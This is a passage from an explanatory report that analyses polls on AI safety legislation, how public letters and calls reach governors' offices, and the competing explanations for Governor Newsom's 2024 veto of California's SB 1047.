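| Create a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Agree most with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 57 | 16 | 27 |
| State legislators should vote for the bill | 47 | 15 | 38 |
| Newsom should sign the bill | 52 | 14 | 34 |

Support fell by 12 points between the opening question and the one about legislators' votes, but opposition fell too. Most of the people who stopped supporting the bill became unsure. One likely reason is that the opening question described the bill, while the later ones just called it "the AI regulation bill, Senate Bill 1047". Respondents who had approved of safety tests for dangerous models may not have felt able to tell a legislature how to vote. Among independents, 47% were unsure what Newsom should do and 40% wanted him to sign.

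Support for the bill's parts varied even more. Requiring safety measures had 74% support, and creating a government office to check that developers took them had 53%. The Chamber's question opened with the less popular part, the new agency.

The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* describes these results as support from an "overwhelming majority". A clear majority, 59%, supported the bill, but fewer than half wanted their representatives to vote for it. Anyone taking the poll to the governor's office would do better to cite the figures for signing, 52% in favor and 14% against, and acknowledge that a third had no view.

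### Why voters answer questions they have not thought about

Pollsters can remove much of the uncertainty from their results by not offering "not sure" as an answer. When Economic Security Project Action gave people only two choices in September, 80% said Newsom should sign. In the July survey, 79% of those who weren't undecided wanted him to sign. The two polls therefore agree about people who had a view, but they give very different impressions of how many people had one.

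In another example from the July survey, respondents could call the bill too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, but had no "don't know" option. Sixty per cent chose "just right". A few questions earlier, 38% of the same people had been unsure how their legislators should vote, so some of them probably chose the middle answer because it was the safest.

People often form opinions about bills on the spot, using whatever the question tells them. In an experiment in the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Few voters can have read SB 1047, and the pollster's summary was probably the first account of its contents that most had come across. Answers formed this way show which goals people approve of, but they are a poor guide to how people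 would react to a month of advertising by opponents.

General feelings about AI have been unstable too. According to CalChamber's *The People's Voice* (2025), 27% of California voters in 2023 expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives and 35% expected a negative one. A year later, the figures were 37% and 29%. The Chamber interprets this as growing optimism, which may be right, but the change is large for a single year, given that the question was about people's own lives.

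Agreement bias adds to the problem. Some respondents tend to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, especially if they are in a hurry or know little about the subject. They can do so repeatedly when a poll lists safety duties and asks whether they support or oppose each one. This is one reason to be careful with very high figures for individual provisions, such as the 77–90% support for nine duties in the Massachusetts poll.

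Asking voters to choose between two policies reduces agreement bias if both policies are realistic. Many polls since 2025 have offered a choice between safety standards and no regulation, which hardly any company publicly demands. When Inquire offered Republicans a lighter set of rules as the alternative, safety measures led by only 11 points in Iowa and 18 in Ohio.

Most of these surveys also used online panels, whose members have often volunteered to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Pollsters give underrepresented groups more weight, but this cannot fully correct for unmeasured differences between volunteers and other voters. Weighting also makes the results less precise. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, whereas the AI Policy Institute gave 5.2 for its July survey, the margin for a random sample of only about 350. The Chamber gave 3.09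 points for its 1,005 respondents, which is the figure for a simple random sample without weighting.

Online recruitment cannot explain why the Chamber and the institute disagreed, since both used it. It probably does not explain the broad support for regulation either, because the telephone poll for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution also found a large majority. Support is also broad when the pollster is not campaigning for a bill. Carnegie California (2025), a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, surveyed 1,601 Californian adults through YouGov in June and July 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. Respondents generally thought the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm, with little difference between parties.

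To measure how much each phrase matters, a pollster would have to show randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same bill. Two experiments from 2026 come close. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents choose between two hypothetical regulations that differ in whether they promote safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms draft them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Because respondents must choose one, a tendency to agree with survey statements cannot favour either, but the experiment does not include state laws. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views on several subjects, including how well safety testing works. Readers may believe that tests work without wanting a law to require them, so neither experiment shows which phrases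 influenced Californians in 2024.

### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A voter can sincerely support an AI safety bill and never think of it again. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute argued that politicians had an incentive to regulate AI, but acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

AI ranked well below the main issues before the midterm elections of November 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, while the economy came first with 84%. AI mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than to supporters of Republican ones (34%). That gap is much wider than most polls find on AI safety rules, so the parties' voters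 may agree on what to do about AI but disagree on how urgent it is.

Asking whether an issue is important inflates its apparent support, because respondents can call every issue important. Ranking issues as priorities is more demanding. In an AP-NORC poll reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, while about eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs. The share for AI laws was roughly half the share of adults who told AP-NORC the same month that government should keep AI under human control.

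AI does worse still when voters have to think of it themselves. When Pew asked what they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, 29% named an economic subject, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration, according to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026). *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that ethics came second, so no more than about 9% can have named AI. The same article lists AI regulation among the leading factors in a September Emerson poll, alongside the war with Iran, jobs and petrol prices. Emerson had asked about particular issues, which probably reminded some voters of AI.

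The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters nationwide on election day. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

Few polls have tested whether a politician's position on a safety bill would change anyone's vote. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 survey, 38% of Californians said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference, a share that rose to 56% among independents. But in the Quinnipiac poll of autumn 2026, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to back a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails.

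Answers of this sort probably exaggerate the effect, because the imaginary candidate has only a position on AI, while a real one also has a party, a record and an opponent. Many of those who say "more likely" would have voted for that candidate anyway. For a governor deciding on a bill, the 38% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of votes at stake in 2024, and the real share was probably far smaller.

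### Is anger about data centres the same thing?

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, were the AI issue that clearly reached voters in 2026. They were a major factor for over half of voters in CBS News exit polls, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included tough positions on data centres in their platforms, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

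CBS News itself says data centres were not the most crucial issue for voters, who could name several major factors, although Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says that a majority called them "a top issue". Opposition to data centres also did not necessarily decide people's votes. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

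Anger about data centres overlaps only partly with support for safety duties. CBS News found that views of data centres were connected to views of AI in general and to concerns about the environment and resources. Someone worried about electricity bills, water or noise may have no opinion on whether a developer should test if its models could help someone make biological weapons.

The split between parties also differs between the two issues. Pew found that 75% of voters who backed Democratic candidates disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, compared with 44% of those who backed Republicans, a gap of 31 points. Another 42% of the Republican group were neutral. On mandatory safety standards, the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found a gap of only five points. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but if both measured the same feeling, the parties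 would probably divide in a similar way.

Data centres and AI safety also call for different laws. A governor can respond to anger about data centres by restricting where companies build them or by making the owners pay more for power, without imposing any safety duty on frontier developers. SB 1047 required data-centre operators to check their customers, but those checks would not have limited where data centres could be built.

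## How does public comment reach a governor's office, and what happens to it?

Unlike poll respondents, people who write to a governor about a bill are self-selected, and they often write after an advocacy group has asked them to. In September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Governor Newsom's desk, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, asked its supporters to write. Readers of the appeal then argued online about whether anyone would read their letters. Accounts by former staff and emails from another governor's office suggest that staff count most messages, read some and show the governor very few.

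### What the campaign asked for

The SB 1047 coalition's website appeal, *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation*, described a custom letter as the most useful thing a supporter could contribute. The letter could run from half a page to two pages and should explain simply why the risks were serious and how the bill would protect the public, without philosophical or highly technical points. Supporters then saved the letter as a PDF and emailed it to the governor's legislative staff.

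The appeal also asked each writer to think of five friends or relatives who might write, especially Californians, parents and people who did not usually get involved in technology issues. A supporter could draft a friend's letter based on what the friend had told them, then send the friend a finished PDF to submit. An official would probably take such a letter for a personal one, though the friend might have spent only a minute on it.

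The SB 1047 coalition listed a phone line, a form on the governor's website, a petition and a ready-made tweet as alternatives. It supplied a script for calls and a sample message for the form, but no sample letter, because it thought letters worked best when each was different. It asked callers and writers to name their town. Organisations could add their names to a joint letter.

### From the inbox to the bill file

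The Legislative Unit in Newsom's office has an email address for letters about bills. The same address appears in *AB 2137 Gov. Office Template Letter* (2024), which JBAY, a charity for foster youth, wrote for a different bill that year, so the fund was following ordinary practice. Calls and web messages probably go to other staff, since the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor's Office Organizational Chart* (2025) lists 11 people in constituent affairs and the mailroom, separate from the legislative staff.

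Each legislative deputy covers a group of subjects. In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Legislative Affairs Issue Areas Chart* (2026), one person handles banking, gambling, cannabis, pensions and labour, among other things. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who writes about how the state makes laws, says in *California Governor's Role in the Legislative Process* (2019) that the deputy responsible for a bill consults the agencies concerned, presents the bill to the governor and recommends a decision.

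The governor also receives a file on each bill, containing the bill, letters for and against it, and several enrolled bill reports ("enrolled" means that both houses have passed the final text). *Enrolled Bill Reports and Gubernatorial Action* (Micheli, 2019) describes at least three reports for a typical bill. The Department of Finance estimates the cost, and usually opposes a bill that the budget does not already cover. The agency responsible for the subject recommends signing or vetoing. The legislature's lawyers, the Legislative Counsel, check for conflicts with other bills and make no recommendation on policy. The reports are confidential while the governor decides, so letter writers cannot respond to the arguments in them.

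Capitol Weekly's *Practical tips for working with the governor's legislative unit* passes on advice from the unit's staff, mainly for lobbyists. The staff want a concise letter about one bill that explains the problem, why the state needs a new law, whether the law can work in practice and what it would cost. They also want a contact who can answer questions. They advise against "excessive doom-and-gloom statements", which supporters of a bill about mass casualties may find hard to avoid.

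The governor's staff want letters within three days of a bill's last floor vote. For SB 1047 that meant 1 September, eight days before the bill reached Newsom. Later letters could still affect his decision, but deputies and agencies might already have begun writing their recommendations.

Older accounts give some idea of how much public mail a governor sees, though there is no similar account from Newsom's staff. Under Pete Wilson, governor in the 1990s, staff put a sample of the mail in each bill's folder, along with a note on the volume of phone calls. A cover sheet summarised the arguments on both sides and gave the advisers' recommendation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Governor Turns to Annual Grind*. Allan Zaremberg, who had run the legislative office for Wilson and his predecessor, George Deukmejian, called it "almost impossible" for one person to make informed decisions on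 so many bills so quickly.

Bob Williams, Deukmejian's deputy legislative secretary, told the Los Angeles Times that he had received 40,000 to 50,000 cards about a single park district bill. He and a staff of ten sorted the mail before the folder went to Zaremberg, then to the chief of staff, who reviewed 60 to 70 bills a day, and finally to the governor (*Fate of 1,200 Bills Lies With Deukmejian as Veto Deadline Nears*).

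Email has replaced most of the cards since then, and Newsom has had fewer bills to consider. The legislature passed 1,900 in the year Williams was describing, the Los Angeles Times reported. In 2024, 1,206 reached Newsom, and he vetoed 189 (Micheli, 2025, *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*). A supporter's message to him about SB 1047 was most likely counted in a total on a summary sheet, and it had a small chance of being included in the sample of letters.

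Lobbyists had better access even in Wilson's day. They flooded the office with calls as the deadline approached, and the most effective ones were available at any hour to answer questions from the governor or his staff.

### New York sends letters through the governor's lawyer

In New York, comments go to the governor's chief lawyer, the Counsel to the Governor, whose office gathers letters from agencies, companies, lobbyists and private individuals and gives them to the governor with the bill, according to the New York State Library. *NYS Legislature* (2011), an article in the Albany Government Law Review, explains that the counsel can ask agencies and affected groups for their views, and that these groups can also write without being asked.

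Experienced groups address the governor's counsel directly. In Reinvent Albany's *Recommend Approval of S.4152/A.5786, Disclosure of Lobbying for Nominees* (2023), several organisations asked Hochul's counsel to recommend that she approve the bill. They evidently thought the counsel's advice mattered, as it did under Nelson Rockefeller, governor from 1959 to 1973. His counsel's memos on the bills he received, held at the Rockefeller Archive Center, usually ended with "Approval" or "Disapproval".

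### What the archives keep

Both states keep letters to the governor in files that the public can eventually read. New York calls these files bill jackets, or veto jackets if the governor vetoed the bill. The New York State Archives has put jackets from 1995 onwards online in *Legislative Bill and Veto Jackets, Series 12590*, and usually receives each year's files early in the following year. On that schedule, the RAISE Act's jacket should have become available in early 2026. It could show who wrote to Hochul and what they asked for, but not what her staff advised, because jackets never include the governor's office's internal memos.

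California's older files show more of that advice. According to UC Law SF's *California Legislative History Research Guide*, they typically contain at least the enrolled bill report and a letter from the bill's sponsor, so historians can read recommendations that were confidential at the time. Public comment is less certain to survive. The University of San Francisco's *Finding California Legislative History* quotes an inventory in which the state's archivists say that letters, petitions and telegrams are "sometimes" in the file, so people may have written to the governor about a bill even if its file has no letters from the public.

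The files on SB 1047 and SB 53 may take longer to appear. The California State Archives' *Legislative Resources* lists governors' bill files only up to 2018, the year before Newsom took office. But the Archives notes elsewhere that state law requires every governor since Deukmejian to hand over their records. The files cover both signed and vetoed bills.

### Does anyone read the letters?

One reader of the 2024 appeal, who had worked for someone in government almost twenty years earlier, advised against spending much time on a letter. That office had recorded each writer's name and added one to the count without reading the letter. The organiser agreed that nobody was likely to read a letter closely and thought writing one should take no more than ten minutes, but still believed the letters needed to differ from one another. The organiser thought one paragraph was enough unless the writer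 had relevant experience, for example as an AI researcher or a company founder.

Emails from the office of Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, partly support both of them. In June 2025 he vetoed a housing bill after thousands of people had called or written, and CT Mirror later obtained more than 14,000 pages of his office's communications. His communications director asked phone staff for daily counts of callers for and against the bill, and most were against it.

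Those staff also reported that most of the opponents who called came from a few wealthy towns, and that many seemed to know the bill only from interest groups' mailers. Many of the emails used the same or similar wording. CT169Strong, a group that opposed the bill, had given its supporters a button that sent a message in a couple of clicks. The communications director later contrasted "generic form letters" with detailed feedback, though he also said staff had carefully reviewed every message.

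Some opponents' messages reached Lamont without going through the phone staff. A man he had met at a boat show emailed him, and a resident of his home town wrote to Lamont's wife, who forwarded the message to him. Most other opponents reached him as part of a daily count.

Washington Governor Jay Inslee received an even more one-sided response in 2018, when the legislature voted to exempt itself from the state's public records law. Seven of the first 1,100 or so callers wanted him to sign the bill. His spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that the emails all seemed personally written, which was unusual for such a large number. The final count was more than 5,500 calls and 11,500 emails, according to Courthouse News.

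Inslee vetoed the bill. According to the Daily Herald of Everett, Washington, he acknowledged the thousands of residents who had written or called, but said he had acted after Democratic legislators asked for a chance to start again. Those legislators may have been responding to public anger themselves, so the two influences are hard to separate. His staff had at least noticed whether the messages were personal.

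### Letters from outside the state

The sharpest disagreement about the 2024 appeal was over whether people outside California should write to Newsom. The organiser encouraged supporters in other countries to write, saying their letters would show Newsom that the world was watching. A reader warned that politicians can use letters from outsiders against a cause by telling their own voters how much outside pressure they are resisting. The reader made exceptions for people with special expertise and for donors to Newsom. The organiser replied that there was reason to think the warning did not apply in this case, but did not give the reason.

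In Connecticut, supporters of the housing bill pointed out that many of its opponents came from one county, and one supporter wrote to Lamont that a single region should not decide policy for the whole state. At least one supporter of SB 1047 wrote from New Zealand, and that bill's opponents could have made the same argument more easily about foreign letters. This does not show that such letters did any harm, but the campaign had little reason to expect them to help much.

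Staff may not always be able to tell where a message comes from. One commenter who was neither Californian nor American used the governor's web form and received an automatic reply that thanked "Californians like you". The campaign asked people to name their town, which gave Californian supporters a way to show they were constituents.

Readers also noticed a warning on the governor's contact page that his office could not receive email attachments, and one who worked in security urged the campaign to stop asking for PDFs. The organiser replied that the governor's office had given the instructions a month earlier, and thought the warning applied only to the web form. Someone suggested also pasting the letter into the email, a precaution that would have taken little effort.

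### What different kinds of message tell an official

A message that takes more effort is usually better evidence of how strongly the sender feels. The times below are rough. The campaign estimated that a personal letter would take ten minutes, but one supporter said that reading the appeal and writing took about thirty.

| Message | Cost to the sender | What an official can learn |
|---|---|---|
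| Petition signature | Less than a minute | How many people agree, but little about how much they care |
| Form letter | About a minute | The sender's position, and often which group organised the campaign |
| Phone call | A few minutes | The caller's position and town, and perhaps how well they know the bill |
| Personal letter | Ten to thirty minutes | The writer's own reasons and any relevant experience |
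| Organisation's letter | Minutes to join a joint letter, hours to write a detailed one | Who expects to gain or lose, and sometimes specific problems with the text |

Surveys of government staff also suggest that personal messages have more influence than form messages, though most of these surveys concern legislatures. In a survey published in 2011 by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises offices in the US Congress, nearly nine in ten congressional staff said that individually written emails would have at least some influence on an undecided member, compared with about half for form emails. Staff may overstate how carefully their office listens, so experiments that vary what politicians receive are a better test. A governor's staff also handle mail from a whole state, which leaves less time for each letter.

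Form letters remain common because organisers can collect them quickly. The Marijuana Policy Project's *Ask. Gov. Newsom to sign cannabis policy improvements into law* covered four bills in one pre-written message, although Newsom's staff want one bill per letter. Supporters of the RAISE Act could send Hochul a ready-made letter stating that 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill's goals. Her staff would have learned the poll result from the first copy, and further copies would have shown only how many people agreed with the letter.

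An organisation's letter can give a governor information that a private citizen cannot. In 2016, Georgia's governor, Nathan Deal, was considering a religious liberty bill that critics said would permit discrimination. The chief executive of Mercedes-Benz USA, which was building its new headquarters in the state, wrote to urge a veto, according to records that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained. Deal could read the letter as a warning from a large employer, however many other letters he received.

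Organisations also try to increase the count. In *Urge Gov. Newsom to Sign Seismic Extension Bill* (2024), the California Hospital Association told members that "the volume of letters is important". It gave them a template and forwarded their letters in daily bundles. It also asked health systems to have each hospital send a separate letter signed by its own chief executive, so a company with ten hospitals could send ten letters.

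## Why did Governor Newsom veto California's SB 1047?

By their own count, supporters of SB 1047 made more than 4,000 calls to Governor Newsom's office in September 2024. He vetoed the bill on September 29. He explained the veto in a message to the state Senate, but many supporters believe the message hid his real reason, which they think was pressure from technology companies and investors. Newsom's statements and actions before and after the veto make some explanations more likely than others, but they don't establish which one was decisive.

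### What the bill required by September

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 with three sponsoring groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, the state branch of Economic Security Project Action. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters, credits the last group with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups. The bill would have funded only a plan for CalCompute, and only if the legislature provided the money.

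SB 1047's safety duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

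Under SB 1047, before spending over $100 million to train a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

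Wiener had already weakened the bill to meet objections. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that he removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, because the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and was mainly symbolic.

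The fiercest argument was about open-source models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown duty would devastate the open-source community. The final text would have required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, so her objection does not apply to it. But developers would still have had to consider what other people might do with modified copies when judging whether a release was safe. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it would have needed to be confident of the model's safety before releasing it. Open-source developers therefore had some reason to worry that companies would stop publishing their largest models.

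### The two campaigns

Most of the supporters' figures below come from the sponsors' press release, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*. The account of the opponents' side draws on news reports and on *Open Letter*, a website where people could sign a request for a veto.

| | For a signature | For a veto |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their staff | Elon Musk, founder of xAI; Anthropic, with reservations; over 120 employees of frontier developers | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
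| Researchers | Over 70 academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, and professors at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities |
| Startups and investors | Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion | Andreessen Horowitz, Garry Tan and Ron Conway; 228 signatures on the open letter, many from founders |
| Organised groups | Several unions, including SEIU and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the National Organization for Women | California Chamber of Commerce; Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group |
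| Politicians | Wiener and three Senate co-authors | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and other California Democrats in Congress |
| Entertainers | Over 125 on a letter to Newsom, including Mark Hamill and Shonda Rhimes | – |
| Members of the public | Over 4,000 calls; over 7,000 petition signatures | – |

Four thousand calls is a moderate number, about one for every 10,000 of California's 39 million residents. The open letter has 228 entries, but at least four people appear twice. Nine entries came from one company, Kindo, and three came from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the public fight against the bill. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

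Accounts of Anthropic's position differ. According to the sponsors' release, Anthropic called the bill good on balance, and Astral Codex Ten counts the company as a supporter. But *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that Anthropic's letter to Newsom neither explicitly supported nor opposed the final version. After the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill imperfect but "a promising first step". Anthropic seems to have preferred the bill to no law, but not to have wanted to campaign for it. Musk endorsed the bill but described the decision as a "tough call".

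OpenAI told Newsom that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill might drive businesses out of California. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also wrote to him and lobbied state legislators before a key vote. Eight California Democrats in Congress signed an open letter asking for a veto, according to an opinion article by Garrison Lovely in The Guardian. Some startup founders threatened to leave the state, and one, Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, wrote on the open letter that his company had already begun moving its offices.

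Opponents also hired lobbyists. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, report that some of the lobbying firms' principals had ties to Newsom. The amount spent on SB 1047 is harder to determine. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. That total also includes lobbying on dozens of other policies, and it covers a period that ended more than two months before the bill reached the governor.

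### The veto message and the replies to it

Newsom objected first to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom's stated reason baffled supporters, since the bill's critics had spent months warning that it would burden small developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an earlier version that covered some models that used less computing power but could be expected to perform as well as the largest ones. The final bill left them out and set the $100 million minimum. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that anyone in California believed Newsom's stated reason was his real one, and said there were good reasons to treat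 expensive models differently, such as keeping costs low for startups.

The objection still had some technical merit. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities at much lower cost. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year from 2027, but it could not have removed the $100 million minimum. A dangerous model that was cheap to train would have been exempt unless the legislature amended the law.

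Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people would use a model. He said it did not consider whether a model would work in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data, and that it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Several signatories of the open letter had also asked for rules based on how models are used. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, urged the governor to regulate use cases so that people would not be afraid to release open-source models.

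Supporters replied that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will not obey a rule against it, so the developer must address the danger before releasing the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a strong supporter of the bill, made this argument at length in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He also claimed that a developer was "in the clear" once a model was safe to release, which understates the yearly audits and reviews that would have followed.

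Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, also disliked Newsom's alternative of writing rules for each use of AI. He feared it would overload ordinary businesses with paperwork, and pointed to a Newsom order that made companies seeking state contracts document every use they made of generative AI. If Ball was right, some of the startups that had asked for a veto might have found the governor's preferred kind of law more burdensome than SB 1047, which did not apply to them.

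In his veto message, Newsom also called for a law based on "empirical evidence and science" that could keep pace with the technology. Senator Scott Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to call it unscientific. The two sides wanted different kinds of evidence. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress called the harms "theoretical", and in 2024 no AI model was known to have caused a mass-casualty event. Supporters wanted rules in place before one did. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he did not explain what evidence short of a catastrophe would have been enough.

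Newsom's suggestion that the bill could not keep pace with AI was less convincing, because the bill required developers to review their protocols every year as models improved and required the state to update the computing thresholds.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California had a role in regulating national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. OpenAI and Lofgren had argued that the matter belonged to the federal government. Newsom preferred to rely for the time being on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, risk studies by state agencies, and the other AI bills he had signed. Wiener responded that companies building extremely powerful systems still faced no binding restrictions.

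### Was it an objection to the policy?

Newsom had promoted the AI industry for years before SB 1047 reached him. He hosted a summit on generative AI in May 2024 and signed a training partnership with the chip company Nvidia in August, while the bill was still in the Assembly, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). In 2023 he vetoed a union-backed bill to require human operators in self-driving trucks, and he vetoed a similar bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Someone who knew this record but not the September campaigns would probably have predicted a veto.

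Newsom's public remarks while the bill awaited his decision fit the same explanation. At Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he said he wanted to maintain California's dominance in AI and worried that SB 1047 might have a chilling effect. On 17 September, the bill's odds of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket, which Mowshowitz attributes to those comments.

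The objections in the veto message fit this history less well. A governor worried about a chilling effect on the industry has little reason to want more of it regulated. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects developers partly by the computing power they use. If he had thought size was the wrong test, he might have been expected to object again. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and does not bar the release of a dangerous model. SB 1047's stricter duties were therefore probably a bigger obstacle than its choice of models, although he may also have changed his mind about thresholds.

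Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with him while the bill moved through the legislature, and that he would have welcomed its criticisms when he could still change the text. Newsom had shown that he could negotiate when he wanted to. In his second veto of a trucking bill, he said he had offered amendments that the other side refused. If Wiener's account is right, Newsom either did not want a workable version of SB 1047 that year or had not settled on his objections by the end of August.

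Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, gave KQED a simpler explanation. He said that people in Sacramento often lack the technical knowledge to predict what such a bill would do. They heard many people in the industry call it dangerous and may have decided that a veto was safer. On this account, Newsom's doubts were sincere, but the opponents' campaign helped create them.

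Mowshowitz looked at share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 threatened the industry. He found no substantial movement in the shares of large technology companies when the bill's chances fell on 17 September, or when markets opened after the veto. The test is limited because most of the startups that complained are not publicly traded. It also doesn't show whether Newsom sincerely believed the bill would harm the industry, only whether that fear was justified.

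### Donors, friends and tax revenue

Newsom has ties to the technology industry. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to help him defeat the 2021 recall, the Los Angeles Times reports. They included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor Ron Conway.

Despite these ties, opposition from technology companies was not enough by itself to get a veto from Newsom. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, even though Chamber of Progress and another large trade group opposed it. He also signed 17 AI bills, including one that requires developers to publish information about their training data. None of these laws exposed the largest AI developers to liability for a disaster, so they are an imperfect comparison to SB 1047.

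The industry would have had influence even without donations such as Conway's, because Newsom had to balance the state budget. Technology wealth accounts for much of the swing in California's income-tax revenue, and the state had recently gone from a large surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry behind those swings.

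Newsom described standing backstage at an AI conference while two experts argued over whether he should sign SB 1047. He told the Los Angeles Times in September that it was the kind of bill "where it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been exaggerating, but if he meant it, the decision depended on people who could speak to him directly, and the 4,000 supporters who called his office could not.

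A spokesman for Newsom said the governor could both protect the public and encourage innovation, and did not have to be either a friend or an enemy of technology.

### Ambition and trusted academics

Many observers thought Newsom's presidential ambitions influenced the veto. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone planning a presidential run in the next four to eight years. KQED pointed out that Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate at the time, so any such plans were probably on hold.

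Ambition is a weak explanation for the veto because it could also have led Newsom to sign the bill. Polls had found clear support for it, and signing would have given him a national achievement and the gratitude of several unions. He may have thought donors would resent a signature for longer than voters would a veto, but that is a guess. Ball suggested that Newsom timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers game so that few people would notice, but the deadline was the next day, so he had little choice of timing left.

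Li's influence is easier to trace. She had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier in 2024, and Pelosi cited her as an authority in a statement opposing the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead an effort to develop AI guardrails, with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing. He clearly trusted Li's judgement, but it is not known whether she advised him privately on SB 1047.

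Supporters of the bill complained that Li ran World Labs, an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Li answered that it would be strange to design safeguards without the experts who build AI, and that the largest companies had even more influence. But Newsom could also have listened to Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, who wanted him to sign. Because the experts disagreed, he could choose the ones who shared his instincts, so Li's advice may have done more to confirm his decision than to shape it.

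### How good is the evidence about Ron Conway?

The bill's supporters attribute a large role in the veto to Conway, a billionaire investor and longtime figure in San Francisco politics who had backed both Newsom and Wiener. Some claims about him and other opponents come from reporting with named sources, while others come from anonymous sources or opinion articles such as Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

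| Claim | Who makes it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
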